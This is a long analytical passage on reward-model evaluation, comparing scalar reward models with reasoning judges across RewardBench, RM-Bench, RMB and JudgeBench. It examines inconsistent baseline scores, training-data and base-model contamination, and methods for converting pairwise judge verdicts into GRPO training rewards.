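| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1 32B, from reasoning model | reasoning judge | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
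| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-0.6B | scalar | 85.2 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-1.7B | scalar | 90.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 82.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-4B | scalar | 93.4 | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 85.8 |

Chen and colleagues reported that their model beat INF-ORM by 2.7 points, but it trails the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which has a quarter as many parameters, by 4.3 points. The 1.7B version also leads their model by 0.9 points, though that gap could be due to chance.

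An appendix to the Skywork paper allows an even closer comparison. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar model from Qwen2.5-7B on their curated pairs, and it averages 83.2 on the same benchmarks, compared with 73.9 for the 7B RM-R1 that started from the Qwen2.5 chat model. The bases are the same or nearly the same, but the scalar model had about 360 times as many pairs. The 9.3-point gap therefore shows how much data can help a scalar model, and is weak evidence about which method is better. Nobody has trained a reasoning judge on 26 million pairs. At RM-R1's settings, one pass over that many pairs would take about 25,000 steps instead of 63 and require more than 180 million written judgments.

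The scalar lead also depends heavily on RMB. The Qwen3-8B version beats RM-R1 by 11.4 points on RMB and by 2.8 on RewardBench, but loses by 1.3 on RM-Bench. RMB's labels come from GPT-4, and people disagree with roughly a quarter of them. If Skywork's overall score gives equal weight to pairs and best-of-N lists, as other papers' scores do, the Qwen3-8B version agrees with RMB's labels on about 86% of the pairs. Some of that agreement may come from learning a language model's preferences, since Skywork's own labels came largely from language models.

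Liu and colleagues also tested their models against human judgments on a private set of pairs. The 1.7B version agreed with people 71.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, although it beats GPT-4o by 4.3 points on RMB. The 4B version did slightly better than GPT-4o on the private set, at 75.6%. The newer scalar models are good, but probably not as good as their RMB scores suggest.

### One model, several scores

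Comparisons like these assume that different papers measure the same thing, which often isn't true. INF-ORM scores 70.9 on RM-Bench in the RM-R1 paper and 75.4 in the main tables of the current Skywork paper. An appendix to that paper gives 73.8, as did an earlier version of its main table. Sampling noise can't explain the spread, because scalar models don't sample their scores.

Averaging explains part of it. The RM-R1 paper averages the four subject scores. Weighting chat, maths, code and safety by their numbers of prompts instead gives

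$$\frac{129(66.3) + 529(65.6) + 228(56.8) + 441(94.8)}{1327} = 73.9,$$

which is almost exactly the 73.8 in the Skywork appendix. The same calculation turns the 67.7 that other papers give for the scalar model ArmoRM into 69.3, and Liu and colleagues list 69.2. They seem to count every comparison equally, at least for these models.

If RM-R1's best judge were scored the same way, it would get 88.2 on RM-Bench instead of 83.9, and its three-benchmark average would rise to 83.0. The Qwen3-4B and 8B versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 would still lead, by 2.2 and 2.9 points, but the 1.7B version would fall slightly behind. Liu and colleagues don't give subject scores for their models, so those models can't be rescored by RM-R1's method.

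The weighting doesn't explain INF-ORM's score of 75.4. Skywork-Reward-V2 reports a 36-point gap between INF-ORM's scores on normal and hard comparisons in its text, but its table gives 80.0 and 54.0, a gap of 26. The table may have changed while the text stayed the same. Comparing the 75.4 with RM-R1's published scores would cut RM-R1's lead over INF-ORM from 2.7 points to 1.2. With both models weighted by prompts, the lead is 3.1.

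The current Skywork paper lists an RM-Bench score of 64.7 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model from 2024. An earlier version of the table listed 72.1, as do Wu and colleagues. The lower figure is probably a mistake. It is the average of 70.5 on easy comparisons, 74.2 on normal ones and 49.3 on hard ones, and no other model in the table does worse on easy comparisons than on normal ones. If the easy score were 92.8, close to that of similar models, the average would be 72.1.

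Other baselines vary even more:

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet**, prompted as a judge, scores 61.0 on RM-Bench in several papers on reasoning judges and 74.5 in the Skywork paper.
- **Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B** scores 60.2 on RMB in *Think Twice* and 69.5 in the Skywork paper.
- **GRM-gemma2-2B**, a small scalar model, scores 88.5 on RewardBench in one of the Skywork paper's tables and 80.5 in another.

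These gaps are several times larger than the benchmarks' sampling error and larger than most of the leads that papers report for new judges.

*Think Twice*, which borrows many of its baselines from RM-R1, gives INF-ORM the same 70.9, and so does *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The three papers may all be repeating one measurement, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the score.

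### Where reasoning judges still lead

Skywork's curation nearly closed the gap with RM-R1 on RM-Bench, but not on the comparisons that test resistance to style.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, as RM-R1 reports it | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, from reasoning model | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 |

On hard comparisons, the Qwen3-8B version trails RM-R1 by 6.6 points, about a fifth of INF-ORM's deficit. Much of the older scalar models' preference for elaborate formatting therefore seems to come from their training data, although the Qwen3 base may also explain some of the improvement. The gap to RM-R1 is probably somewhat larger than 6.6 points because the two scores are averaged differently. The 32-billion-parameter J1 has a clearer lead, scoring 90.3 on RM-Bench, 7.7 points above the scalar Qwen3-8B,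 though it is four times as large.

The gap is wider on JudgeBench, at least against a strong general reasoning model. The table lists the numbers of pairs judged correctly, calculated from the percentages in the Skywork paper.

| Model | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Maths (56) | Coding (42) | All (350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B | 108 | 66 | 46 | 31 | 251 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 97 | 68 | 47 | 35 | 247 |
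| o3-mini, medium effort | 96 | 85 | 48 | 39 | 268 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 104 | 88 | 49 | 42 | 283 |

At high effort, o3-mini gets 32 more pairs right than the scalar model, a difference of 9.1 points. This is large enough to detect on 350 pairs, even without a paired test. JudgeBench's usual scoring rule would also have put o3-mini at a disadvantage.

o3-mini's lead over the scalar model comes almost entirely from reasoning and coding, where working through the problem should help most. On knowledge questions, the scalar model is four pairs ahead, which could be chance. At low effort, o3-mini is no better than the scalar model overall, and it improves mostly on the reasoning pairs when given more effort. But OpenAI didn't train o3-mini specifically as a judge, so its lead is evidence that reasoning helps, not that training judges by reinforcement learning does.

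### ReasonGRM and branch-and-rethink

Two later reasoning judges improved on RM-R1's scores and used nearly the same scalar opponents.

ReasonGRM (June 2025) starts from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and about 80,000 of Skywork's older preference pairs. The researchers first train a copy of QwQ by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. This copy writes several judgments for each pair, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring of those with the right verdict. The score, $R^*$, is the average probability that the model gave to the words of its reasoning multiplied by the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. A judgment with averages of 0.80 and 0.95 scores 0.76 and ranks above one with 0.65 and 0.99, which scores 0.64. The original QwQ then learns to reproduce the selected judgments, and a final round of reinforcement learning concentrates on pairs that it still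 gets wrong at least some of the time.

$R^*$ measures how confident the model was, so it favours fluent and direct reasoning. It can't tell whether the reasoning is correct.

The finished RM-R1 judge scores 92.3 on RewardBench, 86.3 on RM-Bench and 71.3 on RMB, for an average of 83.3. Much of this ability was there before training, when QwQ-32B already scored 90.4 on RewardBench. The first round of reinforcement learning alone brings it to 92.0, the selected judgments to 92.1 and the full recipe to 92.3. The last two steps make no detectable difference on that benchmark.

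*Think Twice* presents BR-RM (branch-and-rethink), which judges a pair of answers in two turns. In the first turn, it picks the one to three criteria that matter most for the pair, such as factual accuracy or safety, and lists possible problems with each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers with those problems in mind and gives a verdict. Training uses GRPO, with a reward of 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for a judgment in the wrong format.

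The 8-billion-parameter version averages 82.6 and the 14-billion one 84.2. Removing the second turn lowers the larger version's score on RMB by 3.7 points. Keeping two turns but dropping the choice of criteria lowers scores by up to 2.8 points. A third or fourth turn makes the judge worse, perhaps because it starts to find faults that aren't there.

The 8B version of BR-RM and two other recent judges have the same base model as one of Skywork's scalar models. One of the two, by Wu and colleagues, reasons only when its initial judgment is uncertain. The other, STEP-GRM from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, is also rewarded in training for its verdicts on individual criteria.

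| Model, all from Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 |
| BR-RM | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| Fast-Slow, combined mode | 92.0 | 87.9 | |
| STEP-GRM | 87.2 | 75.7 | |

The scalar model leads on RewardBench and RMB, while two of the three judges lead on RM-Bench. Wu and colleagues used only 20,000 pairs, so reasoning judges may need far less preference data to reach this level, but they need more computation each time they run. *Think Twice* measured 9.5 seconds per comparison for the 8B BR-RM, more than 600 times the 0.015 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter scalar model. The scalar model looks like the better choice for a developer with many good labels and many answers to score, but a reasoning judge may be better when labels are few or problems take work to check.

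### Which scalar opponents the papers chose

The next table gives each judge's lead over the best scalar model in its own paper and its lead over the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same benchmarks. All scores are as published. A negative number means the scalar model is ahead.

| Judge | Date | Scalar models from Skywork-Reward-V2 in the paper | Lead over best scalar model listed | Lead over Skywork-Reward-V2 Qwen3-8B |
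|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B | May 2025 | none | +2.7 | −4.3 |
| ReasonGRM 32B | June 2025 | none | +4.5 | −2.5 |
| BR-RM 14B | 2025 | none | +5.4 | −1.6 |
| Fast-Slow 8B | 2026 | Qwen3-4B and 8B | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| STEP-GRM 8B | November 2026 | none | +0.9 | −6.7 |

RM-R1 and ReasonGRM came out before Skywork-Reward-V2, so their first versions couldn't have included it. RM-R1's current version could have, but its list of comparison models is unchanged.

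That excuse doesn't apply to *Think Twice*, which names the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper as a source for published results but includes none of its models in a table of nine scalar models. *Think Twice* states that scalar models hit a "distinct performance ceiling" at 78.8, but results in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper put a 4-billion-parameter scalar model at 85.2 on the same three benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues made the fairest choice of the five. They list the two Skywork models built on the same base models as their own, and they acknowledge how much more data those models had. But they describe their accuracy as state of the art while leaving out the Llama-3.1-8B version, which averages 89.7 on their three benchmarks, against 84.3 for their own judge. Their lead over the Qwen3-8B version may disappear under equal scoring. It comes entirely from RM-Bench, where they seem to have compared only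 answers in the same style. If so, the scalar model's RM-Bench score should be its 85.7 on normal comparisons, and the two models would tie at an average of 84.3.

STEP-GRM has the weakest comparison. Its paper came out more than a year after Skywork-Reward-V2, but the six scalar models it lists are all from 2024. It reports that the 8B STEP-GRM has the highest average on RewardBench and RM-Bench, at 81.5. That model would not rank first if the table included INF-ORM, another 2024 model, which averages 83.0 on these two benchmarks by RM-R1's figures. The Qwen3-1.7B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 84.5, and the 0.6B version matches the 4B STEP-GRM at 79.8.

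The generative baselines in that paper are doubtful too. It reports 70.5 on RM-Bench for FARE-8B, the supervised judge by Xu and colleagues, who measured 79.2 themselves. They also measured 79.9 for Qwen3-8B without any judge training, which is higher than the 75.7 of the STEP-GRM model built on it. The two groups may have used different prompts or limits on reasoning length, so the lower score doesn't prove that STEP-GRM's training made the model worse. Including the untrained base model in the paper's table would have shown whether it did.

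It is reasonable to treat Skywork-Reward-V2 with caution. Liu and colleagues list the models among their releases, but not the curated pairs, so other groups may be unable to check the pairs for test items or train a judge on them. Comparing a model trained on 20,000 pairs with one trained on 26 million also can't show which training method is better. These problems justify printing the scores with a warning, but not claiming to beat scalar models in general when the strongest ones are missing.

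A long list of older opponents doesn't make up for this. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. Beating ten such models is therefore much weaker evidence than beating ten independent ones.

Skywork's choice of opponents has a similar gap. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the conference version of the work, states that its scalar models outperform the latest generative reward models. The generative models in the full paper's table all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. The table includes the Llama versions of J1 but omits ReasonGRM, BR-RM, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of J1, which beats the scalar Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench.

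## Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

Two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, both scalar models built on Llama-3.1-8B, have the highest published scores on several reward-model benchmarks. One was trained on the 26 million curated pairs. The other, called the 40M model, was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed. If these scores are sound, the case that reasoning judges are more accurate than scalar models is much weaker. But leaked test items may have raised these scores, and may have raised the judges' scores too.

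### Scores near the ceiling

The two models score 96.4 and 97.8 on RewardBench, where the best scalar models of 2024 had already reached 95. The 40M model also scores 96.0 on RM-Bench. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, lists a best score of 93.3 on JudgeBench.

RewardBench was a poor guide to performance on other benchmarks even before it saturated. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks may improve, worsen or stay the same. The table below shows their results for 24 older scalar models, and its last column averages RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and both halves of PPE.

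| Older scalar models | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven that score below 87 on RewardBench | 83.1 | 54.5 | 63.1 |
| Nine that score above 93 on RewardBench | 94.0 | 74.1 | 64.4 |

Models that score 10.9 points higher on RewardBench score only 1.3 points higher on the other five benchmarks, but 19.6 points higher on RewardBench 2. Shared training data may be one reason, since most of the nine high scorers were trained on Skywork's older preference pairs or started from a Skywork model. Malik and colleagues found that those pairs help particularly with safety and with staying on the question, both of which RewardBench and RewardBench 2 test.

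Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two versions correlate less strongly for other developers' models than for the team's own models. They see this as a possible sign that some developers tuned their models to the first version.

### How much harder RewardBench 2 is

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but part of that drop comes from the format, which has four answers to choose from instead of two. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scores 95.1 on RewardBench. If it had a 95.1% chance of ranking the right answer above each of three wrong ones, independently, it would pick the right answer $0.951^3 = 86.0\%$ of the time. Its actual score is 76.5, so the format could explain up to about half of the drop, and less if the model's errors cluster on the same prompts.

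The sections also vary in difficulty. INF-ORM scores 96.4 on safety and 90.3 on focus, but 69.9 on maths and 41.9 on precise instruction following. The 40M model scores 86.5 overall, but has little room for improvement on safety, where it scores 97.3, or focus, where it scores 99.2. Wizwand lists a best overall score of 92.1. A Stanford database of AI benchmarks still classes the benchmark by Malik and colleagues as unsaturated after tests of 188 models.

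RewardBench 2 is also less likely to be contaminated because most of its prompts are new. Before releasing it in June 2025, Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against twenty widely used language model benchmarks and found no overlap.

### The overlap in Skywork's 80,000 pairs

Skywork released about 80,000 preference pairs in September 2024. The next month, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that one of the scalar models they had trained on these pairs ranked first on RewardBench, and that their data and methods had improved many other top-ranked models.

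Some prompts in the preference data matched prompts in RewardBench. Nathan Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, traced the matches to a source called magpie-ultra. Its makers had given Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and had it write the user's message. Lambert's best guess was that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts, which the model then reproduced. If so, the test prompts reached the preference data without anyone deliberately copying them.

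Lambert's counts add up to 673 matches, against 2,985 items in the benchmark. Maths and code account for 530 of the matches, including 233 of the 447 maths items. The true overlap may be smaller, because the script counted any shared run of seven words, and some of those are stock phrases. The script also compared only prompts, so the matches don't show that any model had seen RewardBench's answers or labels.

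Skywork then removed 4,957 pairs and released a second version with 77,016, according to a copy of the dataset's description on 5radar. Liu and colleagues report that with the filtered data, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 on RewardBench and its 27-billion-parameter model rose from 93.8 to 94.3, so the overlap probably added little to either model's score.

### A marker that gave away the answer

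The magpie-ultra pairs had another fault, which the filtering didn't fix. Chen and colleagues noticed it while preparing data for RM-R1. A model could get these pairs right without reading the solutions, because the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker, normally used to open a conversation turn, that was missing from the chosen answers. The rejected answers also tended to run over several turns, while the chosen ones had just one.

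The faulty source made up about 30% of the Skywork set and was mostly maths and code. Chen and colleagues dropped it and kept the other 54,146 pairs for RM-R1.

This affects both sides of the comparison. Skywork's 2024 scalar models learned from the full set, and INF-ORM, the best scalar model in RM-R1's tables, also used Skywork's data. These models could have learned to detect a marker from nearly 23,000 pairs meant to teach maths and code, which may have held them back in the subjects where RM-R1's lead is largest. This can't fully explain the lead, because Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, released before the Skywork set, scores 59.8 on RM-Bench's maths comparisons, about the same as the 60.6 of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model.

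RM-R1's training data may also be partly contaminated. Skywork's second version removed overlapping pairs only from magpie-ultra, while Lambert's cleaned copy removed them from all six sources. The largest source that RM-R1 kept, with 29,682 pairs, is another Magpie set made with Llama 3.1, so test prompts could have entered it in the same way. Chen and colleagues mark the Skywork models' RewardBench scores as possibly contaminated, but not RM-R1's.

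Other models also used the data, including ReasonGRM and the judge by Wu and colleagues. Data curation for Skywork-Reward-V2 started from the second version of the 80,000-example dataset.

### Zhilin Wang's test on JudgeBench

Zhilin Wang published *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* in July 2025, soon after Skywork-Reward-V2 came out. Its 40M model made large gains on all seven of its benchmarks, even though some of them barely correlate with each other. It also roughly matched o3-mini on JudgeBench without writing any reasoning. Wang doubted these results and looked for a way to test them without access to the training data.

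JudgeBench's 154 knowledge pairs consist of multiple-choice questions and answers to them. Each prompt ends with an instruction to write the chosen letter five times (KKKKK for K). The repetition doesn't affect which answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the five-letter strings from the answers, then scored five Skywork models again.

| Scalar model | Original | Edited | Drop | Net pairs lost |
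|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B, 40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 | 21 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 | 9 |
| 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, first version of the data | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
| 2024, Llama-3.1-8B, second version | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 | 9 |

Wang reasoned that a model that hadn't overfitted to the JudgeBench template would keep its score. All five models fail that test, which suggests that it is too strict. The first 2024 model lost 5.5 points even though it was trained on data released a month before JudgeBench. A scalar model computes its score at the end of the text, so an answer that ends with KKKKK may make the choice easier to read. A drop of about 5 points therefore looks like a normal effect of the edit, and only the remaining 8 or 9 points suggest that the 40M model overfitted.

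Those extra points are suggestive, but the sample is small. The 40M model lost 14 more pairs than the other Llama version. If the edit only turned right verdicts into wrong ones, that difference is 2.8 times its standard error. If ten pairs per model also went from wrong to right, it is 1.7 times, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The item-level results would show how many verdicts changed in each direction.

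*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing" from "benchleaking". In benchmaxxing, developers optimise for a benchmark without training on its items, and the high scores don't carry over to altered versions. In benchleaking, the items enter the training data, and the clearest evidence is that the model can write them out. Wang's result fits benchmaxxing but doesn't establish benchleaking, and a scalar model can't provide that clearest evidence because it writes no text. Wang concluded only that the 40M model had "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark.

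The test also included no models from other developers and no reasoning judges. It gives a reason to distrust one model's JudgeBench score, but it isn't evidence that RM-R1 or J1 would have kept their scores.

Liu and colleagues don't seem to have responded to the test directly, but the current version of their paper describes stricter checks. Their original filter removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. Wang had pointed out that paraphrasing a question or shuffling its options can defeat such a filter. The later check looked for shared runs of 5 to 13 words in the prompts and both answers, then used a language model to separate real matches from common phrases. It found no further contamination, though it could still miss paraphrased items.

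Skywork's private test provides better evidence for the 26-million-pair Llama version, where it agreed with people 81.2% of the time, 5.6 points above the Qwen3-4B version. The current paper also reports that the Llama version trained better policies. Skywork ran both tests itself, but the results suggest that at least part of the Llama version's advantage is real.

### The gap between Llama and Qwen

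Wang saw another clue in the choice of base model. Llama-3.1-8B is about a year older than Qwen3-8B but makes a much better reward model when both are trained on Skywork's pairs. With identical data, it scores 10.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 6.6 points higher on JudgeBench. Wang gives larger gaps of 13.4 and 10 points, but these compare Qwen3-8B with the 40M Llama model, which had extra data.

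These are still large. Liu and colleagues' results for other bases help to put them in context:

| Base model, all with Skywork's curated pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.6 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.1 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |

The Llama family has no general advantage, since the 3-billion-parameter version does slightly worse than Qwen3-4B. Moving from that version to Llama-3.1-8B adds 11.7 points on RM-Bench, while doubling the size of Qwen3 adds only 1.0. Wang's suggestion that Llama 3.1 had already seen some of the test material would explain this difference. Lambert's discovery about magpie-ultra also supports this explanation, though it concerned the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

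But Gemma-2-9B is also older than Qwen3-8B and beats it, so Qwen3 may just be a weak base for scalar models. The Llama version leads Qwen3-8B by 5.9 points even on RewardBench 2, which had been public for only a month when Skywork released its models. I think leakage probably explains some, but not all, of Llama's lead on the older benchmarks.

### Tests with rewritten prompts

Rewriting the items is the obvious defence against contamination, although *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* warns that a rewritten benchmark can also leak once it is public. Two groups have tested Skywork's models on rewritten items.

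*Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether each of ten alterations to RewardBench's chat items made reward models significantly worse. The Llama-3.1-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 got worse under eight and the Qwen3-8B version under seven. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models from 2024 got worse under five, and its 27-billion-parameter ones under none. The largest effects were nearly the same size for the Llama and Qwen3 versions, so the Llama version doesn't seem unusually dependent on exact wording.

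In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) took prompts from six public benchmarks, had them rewritten into more complex versions, and collected new answers from 20 language models. For every pair of reward models, they picked the ten comparisons on which the two disagreed most, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which reward model was right. On a sample of 200 comparisons, Claude's choices matched the majority view of three researchers 94.5% of the time.

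Of the ten reward models in this comparison, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 2024 ranked first, siding with Claude 91.6% of the time. The Llama-3.1-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 ranked last at 24.9%, and the Qwen3-8B version scored 37.6%. On RewardBench 2, however, the Llama version scores 8.3 points higher than the 2024 model.

These percentages are win rates in disagreements between two models, not ordinary accuracies. One model's win is generally the other's loss, so the ten rates average 50%. The Llama version lost three in four, but these were the most extreme disagreements among thousands of answers, and some were about taste. In one, both answers correctly explain that lemmings don't follow each other off cliffs, but a Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude preferred the longer one. A model with a slight bias toward shorter answers could do very badly in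 a contest like this without having memorised anything.

Both studies find that the older 27-billion-parameter model holds up best, which may reflect its size as much as its data. Luo and colleagues included no reasoning judges, so their comparison can't show whether such judges do better on unfamiliar prompts. Wang called for benchmarks with private data, but the six used in this debate are all public.

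### Leaked test items in base models

A developer can filter every preference pair and still have a contaminated judge, because the base model may already have been trained on the test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, reports direct evidence of this in some public base models. In its experiments, each model received a few solved examples and a test question, then kept generating text after its answer. Some models produced other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, although none of these had been in the prompt.

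Several of the affected tests supplied questions for reward-model benchmarks. The last column gives the highest share that any of the four base models wrote out.

| Test | Reward-model benchmarks that use it | Highest share written out |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | RewardBench, RM-Bench | 96.3% |
| GPQA (science) | PPE Correctness | 34.6% |
| MBPP (code) | PPE Correctness | 9.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | PPE Correctness, JudgeBench | 0.4% |
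| MATH (maths) | RM-Bench, PPE Correctness | 0%, on a subset of 500 |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base has all five of these maximums, though on MATH it ties with the other three models at zero. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowers its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last of the four. The same correction lowers DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average by only 1.5 points.

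Leaks like these could inflate the scores of reasoning judges in particular. If the base model remembers the solution to a maths or coding problem, a judge that solves the problem first can write that solution down and pick the answer that matches. Its score would then reflect recall rather than judgment. A scalar model built on the same base model may benefit too, but it can't write the solution out and check the answers against it.

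Contamination can have a large effect on problem-solving scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3 on six maths and science tests after training on a mixture that included three copies of them, compared with 42.5 after training on a similar amount of clean data. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 started from the same chat model. Nobody has measured how much of such a gain would carry over to judging.

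Contamination may be less serious for RM-R1 and J1, because their base models are older than the four tested. None of the four reproduced anything from MATH, and maths is where reasoning judges gain most. But a match counted only if the model reproduced the complete question and reference answer word for word, so a model could have memorised many of the answers and still scored zero.

Contamination is less likely to bias comparisons between models trained from the same base. J1's 8-billion-parameter judge and its scalar counterpart share a base, so any test items in its training data were there for both. RM-R1 and INF-ORM use bases from different families, and one base's training data may have included more of RM-Bench than the other's. Changing the numbers in RM-Bench's maths problems and rescoring both kinds of model would show which relies more on memorization, but nobody seems to have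 published such a test.

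## Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards for training

Even a reliable pairwise judge can be awkward to use in policy training, because GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, often eight, and requires a reward for each. A scalar model outputs each reward directly. RM-R1 and the main J1 judges only pick the better of two answers, so developers have to convert their verdicts into rewards.

Because GRPO standardises the rewards within each group, a conversion only has to get the relative positions right among answers to the same prompt.

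### Average win rate

The most direct conversion compares every answer with every other and rewards each one for the share of comparisons it wins. For $G$ answers, the reward of answer $y_i$ is

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\big[J(y_i, y_j) = y_i\big],$$

where $J(y_i, y_j)$ is the answer that the judge prefers, and the bracket counts as 1 if that is $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use this formula. (Yixin Liu led this work at Meta and Yale, which is separate from Skywork's.) *RRC* multiplies the number of wins by a constant instead, which gives the same advantages.

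Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the average reward in a group is always 1/2. (The Meta and Yale paper gives the average as zero, but the difference has no effect because GRPO subtracts the mean.) A policy could therefore improve throughout training while its average reward stayed the same. Liu and colleagues track progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's during validation.

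Win rates also don't measure how much better one answer is than another. If a judge's verdicts on eight answers form a consistent ranking, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The best answer gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether the eight are nearly identical or range from excellent to useless. A narrow win counts the same as an easy one, although *RRC* argues that win counts reflect differences in quality.

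### What a cycle hides

Verdicts can also contradict each other. Suppose A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B. The mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.289, so A's advantage is (1 − 0.5)/0.289 = 1.73. The last column shows the advantages if B had beaten D.

| Answer | Wins | Win rate | Advantage | Advantage if B beat D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.34 |
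| B | 1 | 1/3 | −0.58 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 1/3 | −0.58 | −1.34 |

The policy still learns to write more answers like A. But B, C and D get identical rewards, as they would if the judge had found them equally good and split the points. If the judge was wrong about B and D, that one error in six comparisons turns B's advantage from positive to negative and penalizes D too little.

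*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found such cycles with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They were generally more common when the models being compared were close in quality, and more common with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge than with GPT-4-Turbo. Neither judge was trained for judging by reinforcement learning, so the rates may not carry over to RM-R1 or J1. The pattern is still worrying for policy training, because all the answers come from one model and are often about equally good.

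*RRC* resolves cycles by having the judge compare each pair several times and applying the largest majorities first. Suppose B beats C by 5 votes to 0, C beats D by 4 to 1, and D beats B by 3 to 2. The method places B above C and then C above D. B must then rank above D, despite the 3-to-2 vote for D. This produces a full ranking, but five votes per pair require five times as many calls to the judge.

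### One fixed reference answer

Another method uses fewer judge calls by comparing each answer with a single reference, so eight answers need eight calls. In the version that *RRC* describes, the policy writes the reference by greedy decoding. Each sampled answer's reward is the probability that the judge gives to the token naming that answer the winner.

This works badly with judges that reason. A judge that gives its verdict immediately might assign two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.8, which separates them. But once a judge has written an argument for one side, it usually assigns the matching verdict a probability close to 1. The reward then shows little more than whether an answer beat the reference. If all eight did, their rewards are almost equal, and GRPO magnifies the tiny differences that remain.

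How the answers compare also depends on which one is the reference. In the four-answer example, if B is the reference, D beats it and C loses to it, so D looks better than C. If A is the reference, B, C and D all lose and look the same. *Think Before You Score* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated images, describes this dependence on the chosen opponents as a general drawback of sparse comparisons.

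*RRC* also tries several references, which it calls anchors. With eight answers, three anchors take 24 calls, slightly fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair, but four take 32. Anchors therefore substantially reduce the number of calls only for larger groups or when there are very few anchors. Comparing all pairs of $m$ answers takes $m(m-1)/2$ calls, which grows much faster than the $m \log m$ that *RRC* gives.

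### Tournaments

A knockout tournament needs only seven comparisons for eight answers, since each comparison eliminates one. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trains pairwise judges with GRPO on about 420,000 pairs and uses a knockout to pick the best of eight solutions to maths problems. With its 32-billion-parameter judge, the chosen solution is right 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a round-robin whose results are converted to Elo ratings.

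But GRPO also requires comparing the losers, which is harder than picking a winner. In the four-answer example, A wins the knockout under any draw, but second place goes to C if A meets B first, to D if A meets C first, and to B if A meets D first.

*Reward Reasoning Model* uses Elo ratings for policy training. Each of eight answers is compared with four randomly chosen others, for 32 comparisons in total. Only 28 different pairs exist, so some comparisons must be repeats, and the sampling takes more comparisons than judging every pair once.

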